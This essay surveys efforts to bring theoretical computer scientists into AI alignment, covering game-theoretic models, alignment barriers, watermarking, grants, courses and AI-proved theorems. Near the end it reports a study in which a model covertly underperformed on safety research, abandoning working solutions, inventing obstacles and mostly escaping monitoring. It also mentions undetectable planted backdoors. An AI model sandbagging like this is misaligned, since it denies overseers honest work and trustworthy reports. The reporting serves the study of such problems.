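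In a model from game theory, competition between AI advisers can make up for imperfect alignment. Aaron Roth, a theorist at the University of Pennsylvania, covers this idea in a 2026 course. Suppose a patient who will buy either medicine X or medicine Y consults two AI advisers that know everything relevant. Each adviser's payoff is the patient's benefit plus a fee, which the first adviser earns if she buys X and the second if she buys Y. If the fees are equal, the average of the two payoffs is the patient's benefit plus half a fee, whatever she buys. So if telling her everything would make her better off, it would also raise the average, and at least one adviser would gain by doing it. In equilibrium, she therefore does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser.

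The same reasoning applies whenever some weighted average of the systems' goals matches the user's. But this is a strong assumption. If both advisers earned the fee on X, neither might mention that Y was better. AI companies train on similar data and may all profit when people spend more time with their products, so their systems' biases may not cancel out. Researchers could test the assumption by measuring the biases of many systems and checking whether any weighting cancels them out. They would also have to check whether real systems reach an equilibrium.

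### Barriers

Other theorists have looked for limits that no method of alignment could avoid. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems with different starting beliefs try to reach approximate agreement about a list of tasks. Even if the participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, the amount of communication they need grows with the number of tasks and participants. If their computing power is limited and their messages are noisy, the time they need can also grow exponentially with the number of a task's possible states. A task with thirty yes-or-no features has about a billion states, and one of Nayebi's bounds exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

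Nayebi reasons that if something is inefficient even for ideal participants, nobody should attempt it in practice, and concludes that developers should align systems to a small set of values instead of to all human values. The conclusion depends on how closely real tasks resemble the hard cases. People who agree about one task often agree about many similar ones, and Nayebi advises developers to exploit these similarities. The bound for scheduling on selfish machines was also correct, but it no longer applied once the designer could watch the machines work. Experiments could show that agreement on actual tasks takes far less communication than in the hard cases, though this wouldn't refute Nayebi's theorem.

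Nayebi's small set of values is meant to make a system corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. If a system adds all its goals into one score, a large enough reward for the task can outweigh any fixed penalty for resisting. Nayebi instead ranks the goals in strict order, with deference to people first and the task last. In a simple model, the system's best policy is then corrigible whatever the person overseeing it does. This assumes that developers can train a system to have these goals in this order. Nayebi leaves open whether they could collect enough data to do so, which may well be the hard part.

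Some barriers concern inspecting models rather than reaching agreement. Aaronson notes that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input makes a given network produce a certain output. This worst-case result rules out an efficient method that works on every network, but leaves open how hard the problem is for networks people actually train. Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that, for some kinds of model, a developer could plant hidden behaviour that no efficient test would find. Their argument is more relevant to typical cases because it relies on problems that theorists believe are hard on average. Aaronson reports that other researchers have since found technical issues with the argument and that the situation needs clarifying.

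### Watermarking

Watermarking is a much narrower problem, and its goal can be stated exactly. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word at random, with some words more likely than others. Shortly after joining OpenAI in 2022, Aaronson looked for a way to hide a signal in these choices. Someone with a secret key should be able to recognise the model's text with more than 99.9% confidence, while the probability of each word stays the same.

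Aaronson's method replaces the model's random choices with pseudorandom ones. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "big" or "large" next. The key and the preceding words determine a random-looking number between 0 and 1 for each option, and the model picks the word with the higher number. To anyone without the key, this looks like a coin toss. Someone with the key can work out the numbers for the words in a text. They average about 0.5 in ordinary text, but about 0.67 where the model made choices like this one, because it took the higher of two numbers each time. Over 400 such choices, ordinary text would practically never score that high by chance. A more general formula handles words with unequal probabilities. Where only one word is possible, the method can't add a signal.

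The requirement that nobody without the key can tell the difference comes directly from cryptography. So does the pseudorandomness that satisfies it, which relies on average-case hardness. Anyone with the key can also test the detector on real text.

OpenAI never deployed the scheme, partly because it worried that customers would hate it and switch to another company's model. According to Aaronson, Google DeepMind has deployed a very similar scheme in Gemini as part of SynthID, but in late 2025 people still had to apply to use the detector, and Google rarely approved them. The deployment therefore did little to help professors who wanted to know whether students had written their own essays.

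The definition also covers only unaltered text. Translation changes the words, so the signal is lost. Theorists are now trying to define a watermark in the ideas of a text instead of its wording, which is much harder to state mathematically. Some alignment researchers have told Aaronson that they care about preventing catastrophe, not about catching students who cheat. He replies that watermarking raises the more general question of whether people can mark an AI system so that its output always remains recognisable.

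## Recruiting theorists into alignment

Aaronson designed his watermark because OpenAI had recruited him to work on alignment. Since then, a government fund, a small research centre and several university courses have tried to bring in more theorists. In 2026, AI models began solving problems that theorists had spent their careers on, which gave many of them a reason to reconsider their work.

### One theorist's route

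OpenAI approached Aaronson in the spring of 2022. In a 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, he recalled that people there had read his blog and wanted him to spend a year thinking about the foundations of AI safety. He was sceptical, because he worked on quantum computing and thought that others knew far more about AI. He had studied AI for a year or two as a graduate student around 2000, but was frustrated that he couldn't make clean mathematical statements about the questions that mattered, as he could in quantum computing.

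He had also known since the mid-2000s people who worried about AI, but had kept his distance from their research. He thinks a science needs a clear mathematical theory or experiments, because researchers need an outside check on whether they are wrong. Theorists of quantum computing had waited decades for interesting experiments, but they knew exactly what a quantum computer would be. Deep learning researchers had hardly any theory but could run experiments on an enormous scale. People working on alignment had neither, and he compared much of what they wrote to theology. He changed his mind and began looking for a theory of alignment when language models such as GPT gave researchers something to test safety methods on.

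OpenAI's alignment team was most excited about debate, but Aaronson's best-known result there was the watermark, which OpenAI declined to use. According to Aaronson's blog archive for August 2026, Anthropic now watermarks the text its Claude models write, using a scheme derived from his, and says that anyone will be able to check for the mark. Anthropic apparently did this to comply with European Union rules, and OpenAI has suggested that it will follow. Aaronson never published a paper on the scheme because other researchers had improved on it by the time he sat down to write one.

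Aaronson's one-year leave became two years. He then received a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, to build a theory and alignment group at the University of Texas at Austin. In late 2025 the group was looking for doctoral students, and for postdoctoral researchers to start in autumn 2026. It was also looking for problems to work on, and Aaronson offered it to alignment researchers as "a sort of theory consulting shop". He said that the search for good problems raises his central difficulty with the field, which is that nearly all its progress has come from trying things out.

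One problem that reached him this way came from Eric Neyman of ARC, the research centre Christiano founded. Training turns a huge amount of data into a much smaller model. Some facts about the model may be easy to work out with the training data but hard with only the model. Neyman asked whether a digest of the training process, about as long as the model, would always be as useful as the full record of training.

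Aaronson's possible counterexample uses powers and remainders. Suppose the training data is the number 47 and the model is 29, the remainder when 2^47 is divided by 33. Someone who knows the 47 can also find the remainder for 5^47, which is 14. The number 7 would be an equally good digest, because 2^7 and 5^7 leave the same two remainders. The 7 is the remainder when 47 is divided by 20, but finding the 20 requires the factors of 33, because 20 is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). If 33 is replaced by a number with hundreds of digits, and the exponent is much longer still, nobody knows how to find a short digest efficiently.

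A theorist who has never trained a network can work on this question, which makes it good for recruiting. It also means the answer might depend on a fact about factoring that has nothing to do with trained networks.

Aaronson recorded his motives at the time, which is rare. In *Understanding vs. impact*, Aaronson (December 2025) called his career in theory self-indulgent and only a few steps above learning to solve Rubik's Cube as fast as possible. He felt that he should be doing something to make advanced AI go well, but he didn't know how, or see why he would succeed where other clever people had failed. Goldwasser remembered no such pressure to be useful when she was a student at Berkeley.

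### Grants, prizes and visiting posts

The largest programme is UK AISI's Alignment Project. In August 2025, when it had £15 million, Irving advertised it on a forum for users of the proof checker Lean (*UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, 2025). By the end of the first round, it had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Recipients could also get computing time and regular advice from an alignment researcher. The fund was open to researchers in many fields, from computer science to cognitive science, and the institute's overview names no recipients and gives no breakdown by subject, so it doesn't show how much money went to theorists.

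The institute has closed applications. It said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. This makes recruitment harder, because a theorist who gives up an established line of work needs support for longer than one grant lasts. By contrast, Goldwasser and Micali had faculty jobs at MIT within about a year of presenting their first paper on encryption.

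Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, now advise the fund. In statements published by the UK AI Security Institute, both support the search for provable guarantees. Goldwasser's reason is that AI systems are attractive targets for attackers. Lincoln's is that provable guarantees suit problems "where your solution must be robust to optimization pressure". Statements on a funder's own website are partly publicity, but few people have more standing with theorists than Goldwasser, and her argument that there is an adversary is the same one that had worked for cryptography.

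The institute also held an invitation-only conference in London from 29 to 31 October 2025, with some help towards travel. The aim was to get more experts in complexity theory, other kinds of theory and software verification to work on safety, including people who had never done so. When one reader of Irving's advertisement asked, "Why complexity theory?", Irving replied with links to the institute's research agenda. Diffie and Hellman could have answered the same question about cryptography in a sentence, because a code is useless unless breaking it is a hard problem. The 2001 workshop on mechanism design also welcomed newcomers, but by then Nisan and Ronen had given them a definite model to prove theorems about.

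In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows, even when tampered cameras would show people something else. *ELK prize results* (2022) reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody had solved the problem. The money went to promising ideas, which the judges had to choose using their own judgment because the problem had no mathematical statement.

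A year later ARC took the opposite approach, offering $5,000 for an answer to either of two self-contained questions about filling in the missing entries of a matrix. It would accept a fast algorithm or a proof, under any published hardness assumption, that none exists. A theorist could attempt these questions without knowing or sharing ARC's beliefs about AI.

ARC also takes on visiting researchers for ten weeks and offers permanent jobs to those who suit the work. It particularly wants graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, theoretical computer science, machine learning theory or theoretical physics. The visits let both sides find out whether a change of field makes sense before making a longer commitment.

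In cryptography, targeted money came after theorists had taken up the subject. Alignment funders are offering such money in the hope that a community of theorists will form. That could work, but neither cryptography nor mechanism design shows that it does.

### Courses

Blum's course at Berkeley led Goldwasser and Micali to cryptography, so it is reasonable to look for an equivalent course in alignment. Several theorists now teach one. Hazan taught one of the earlier examples, a Princeton seminar in autumn 2023 on the risks of AI, alignment methods and approaches from game theory (Hazan, *Teaching*).

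Barak began teaching a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard in autumn 2025. In the syllabus, *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), he asks for experience with proofs, probability and information theory, and enough programming to train a basic neural network. At most of the 13 meetings, a group of students was to present an experiment. In one, some students would try to break a model's safeguards while others measured how much better the model resisted when it reasoned for longer. Guest speakers came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the topics included content policy, economics and military uses of AI. Barak disclosed that he also works at OpenAI, a potential conflict of interest, and wrote that he would count it as a great success if graduates of the course worked on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

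Students liked the course, giving it an average rating of 4.43, compared with 3.99 for the department, in an evaluation that 44 of 65 students completed (Harvard, 2025). In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant urged other universities to run something similar and shared the materials. Notes posted by Barak (2026) show the course running again in autumn 2026, with a lecture by John Schulman on how models learn to exploit the way people grade them. None of this shows how many students went on to work on alignment. The course also teaches mainly experimental work, so a theorist who took it might well move into alignment but stop doing theory.

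Aaron Roth's 2026 course at the University of Pennsylvania stays closer to theorists' usual tools, with models of competing AI advisers and theorems about them. Aaronson, whose course at Texas began in autumn 2026, found that the subject had no standard textbook and no accepted body of mathematics. He therefore runs the course like a humanities seminar, in which a student presents each reading and the class argues about it (Aaronson 2026, *AI Alignment Theory Course*). The 26 readings he had listed by October include papers on debate and on hidden backdoors, but also Anthropic's constitution for Claude and Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster.

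Blum could spend most of a term on algorithms for number theory and then show his students an open puzzle that those algorithms might solve. Nobody can yet teach alignment that way. Still, John Dunbar, one of the students who presented papers in Aaronson's seminar, had already proved a theorem about random neural networks with Aaronson while he was an undergraduate. Dunbar is only one example, but his case is the same kind as Goldwasser's.

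When Christiano was setting up ARC, someone asked him which parts of theoretical computer science would be most useful for alignment. He said that learning theory was definitely the most relevant. He also recommended any area where people design and analyse algorithms while working with fuzzy definitions, particularly cryptography, online algorithms and algorithmic game theory. But he thought these were much less efficient preparation, especially for someone who studied them without doing research. In his view, then, cryptography prepares people for alignment by giving them practice at turning a vague worry into a definition. Students get little of that practice from textbooks, where the definitions are already finished.

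### What it costs to change topic

Two large studies have measured how scientists respond to incentives to change topic and how their work fares after they switch. Neither covered theorists moving into alignment.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers estimated how willing scientists were to apply for targeted grants that would take them away from their existing work. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health, which lets biomedical researchers propose their own topics but also sets aside money for topics it chooses. He found that it takes a substantial amount of funding to get a scientist to change direction even slightly. But the scientists who pursued targeted grants seemed to be more productive, and he thought this might more than make up for the extra cost.

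*The pivot penalty in research* (Ryan Hill and colleagues, 2025) examined millions of papers and patents. It measured how far researchers had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those the same researchers had cited before. In 2020, 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest away. The gap has grown over the past five decades. It appears in nearly every field and at every career stage, and also among researchers pushed into a new subject by outside events, such as those who turned to COVID-19.

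Taken at face value, these results suggest that grants are an unpromising way to create a new field. But theorists may find it easier to change fields than biologists do, since a biologist may have to replace a laboratory and retrain its staff, while a theorist mainly has to read. Theorists can also use their existing tools in the new field, as Nisan did when he applied communication complexity to auctions.

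Citations are also a poor measure of what funders want. Conferences repeatedly rejected the paper that introduced zero-knowledge proofs, and Aaronson's watermark, which two large companies now use in some form, had no paper to cite. Hill and colleagues describe what usually happens to researchers who change fields, but founding a field takes only a few unusual successes. A funder that accepts this should expect most of its grants to fail and judge a programme by its best results, which may take ten years to recognise.

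### When proofs become cheap

The studies assume that a scientist who changes topic leaves a field where her expertise is still valuable. For theorists, this became doubtful on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Its model had made headway on roughly one in eleven of the approximately 4,000 problems the company tried, using about three hours of heavy computing for each one it solved. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to approximate. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She spent the following weeks studying the AI's proof and then gave talks to explain it.

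AI models also refuted conjectures that other theorists had relied on. William Gasarch had just published a textbook on hard problems with two co-authors when three of its conjectures were refuted, which made three chapters out of date. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) reported the news in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

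He had already written in a September blog post that he did not expect to "ever again prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it" (complexity archive of Aaronson's blog, 2026). He no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about careers, and he urged mathematical researchers who felt the same way to join the "dozens" of colleagues who had turned to alignment. One of them was Mike Winer, a theoretical physicist who had been a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton before he moved to ARC.

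Fortnow took it much more calmly. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he compared using language models to attack P versus NP to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon, and repeated that he expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson had written on 25 November that he felt, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow's other posts that autumn discussed how the profession should adapt. He passed on a proposal that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards and test how well the candidate understands them. He advised job seekers to mention AI in their research statements. He expected the strongest theory students to find good positions but thought the next tier would find it harder than before.

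Theorists have less reason to move into alignment if Fortnow is right, because they still have their deepest problems to themselves and can adjust without leaving the field. If Aaronson is right, the old career is ending and alignment is one of the few places where a theorist's skills might still matter. So far, the evidence that theorists are moving into alignment is Aaronson's count of dozens and a few named people, and nobody has published figures.

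Theorists' motives for choosing problems have changed. Micali thought that people who want recognition should solve a well-defined problem that others already care about. A young theorist who follows that advice now may spend three years on a problem that an AI model solves in an afternoon. This makes vaguer problems relatively safer to work on, and alignment has many of them.

But other work competes with alignment for the same theorists. Someone has to make sense of the new proofs, many of which are barely readable. OpenAI has promised $5 million to a Simons Foundation initiative that helps mathematicians do this, and Anthropic paid two theorists, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, to write up its model's results on two famous problems. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants mathematicians to stop asking what will happen to them and decide which mathematics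 they want to exist. The organisers of FOCS have also been surveying theorists about how the conference should change.

Resentment of AI companies may also keep some theorists out of alignment. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a post on Tao's blog (Tao, 2026). They released it within days of OpenAI's disputed announcement about the Navier-Stokes equations, a famous problem on which other mathematicians had been making progress. Aaronson signed too, although he noted that the declaration makes no clear demand. A theorist who thinks AI companies have treated mathematicians badly may not want to work for one, or may decide that this is why someone independent should study alignment.

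### What theorists are still for

Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra argued in a September 2026 guest post on Aaronson's blog that if models can prove theorems, the scarce skill is deciding what to prove. They imagined a machine in 1965 that could determine whether any given problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. People would still have wanted to know why some problems have one and others don't, and the theory of NP-completeness would still have been worth having. They think humans will keep supplying definitions, questions and explanations, because these come from human curiosity and practical needs.

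They also proposed that the main theory conferences add a track for papers of under ten pages that introduce a definition, a question or an explanatory theory. Authors could state theorems without printing the proofs, as long as they supplied a computer-checked version, and reviewers would ignore how hard the proofs were. The three say that conceptual papers now often do badly with reviewers for lack of technical depth.

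This would suit alignment well, because alignment needs better models more urgently than harder theorems. A conference track that rewarded good definitions would let a young theorist work on alignment and still get a job in a theory department. It would also cost far less than a grant programme. The three authors admit that theorists of their generation mostly solved problems and would have to practise the other skills.

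They also admit that the next generation of AI models might come up with definitions too, and Fortnow has suggested that AI may soon devise research projects. In that case alignment researchers might hand the whole job to the models. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) gives one reason for caution. After staff noticed that the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles during some safety research, they gave it matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as capabilities research, but about 10% when they presented it as safety research. It did not say that it was holding back, and the company's monitoring systems mostly missed the underperformance. An earlier model had shown essentially no such gap.

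The experiment used coding tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about theory. A proof checker gives good protection against a model that submits a false proof, but none against a model that withholds a proof it has found or proposes a definition of good behaviour that it knows is too weak. An independent person refuted Popek's formula for a secure operating system in a few minutes, and alignment will need such people, though perhaps not very many, for as long as nobody can be sure that the models are trying.

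### Four ways to recruit

The cheapest approach is to publish clean problems and wait. Theorists can then contribute without changing jobs or giving up their expertise, which avoids most of the cost that Myers measured. This has worked on a small scale, when Christiano's question about coincidences in networks led to the theorem by Aaronson and Dunbar. But writing a clean problem is most of the work, and a badly chosen one can occupy people for decades with no practical benefit, as the scheduling conjecture did. A problem clean enough for a stranger to pick up can now also be given to an AI model, so publishing problems may still get them solved, but it has become a weaker way to recruit people.

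Embedding theorists with practitioners helps with the shortage of good problems, because theorists can find problems themselves. The researchers who analysed drafts of TLS 1.3 caught a flaw while the designers could still fix it. Aaronson came up with a watermark within months of arriving at OpenAI, before chatbots were widely used. But OpenAI then decided whether to use it, and gave priority to customers' likely reactions. An employer can also decide what its staff may publish. GCHQ kept the public-key methods invented there secret, so outside researchers couldn't build on them. Short visits and outside advisory roles reduce the employer's control, though a visitor will see less of what goes wrong.

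Students are cheaper to fund than professors and have less to unlearn. Goldwasser and Micali were both students when they defined secure encryption, and neither had a reputation to protect. Hill and colleagues found a penalty for moving away from earlier work at every career stage, but a student with no earlier papers has hardly anything to move away from. However, a doctorate takes about five years, and many people in the field expect AI to change beyond recognition sooner than that. Students also need jobs afterwards. The jobs MIT gave the first cryptographers were the most important part of their support, so a plan to fund alignment doctorates is incomplete if it doesn't consider who will hire the graduates.

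Established theorists could help with that, since they sit on hiring and conference committees. When a well-known theorist changes subject, others take it as a sign that the subject is respectable. Nisan's move into mechanism design and Papadimitriou's tutorial at FOCS both had that effect. Myers's finding that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists also favours recruiting them. But there is no sign that anyone paid Nisan to move, and a famous professor who accepts a large grant may mostly relabel work she was doing anyway. A funder can partly guard against this by asking what the applicant would stop doing if she got the money.

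No one has compared these approaches by their results. The Alignment Project is well placed to start, because it has just funded more than 60 projects at once. If it kept the applications it narrowly rejected, it could check in five years whether the people it funded were more likely to be working on alignment than the people it turned down.
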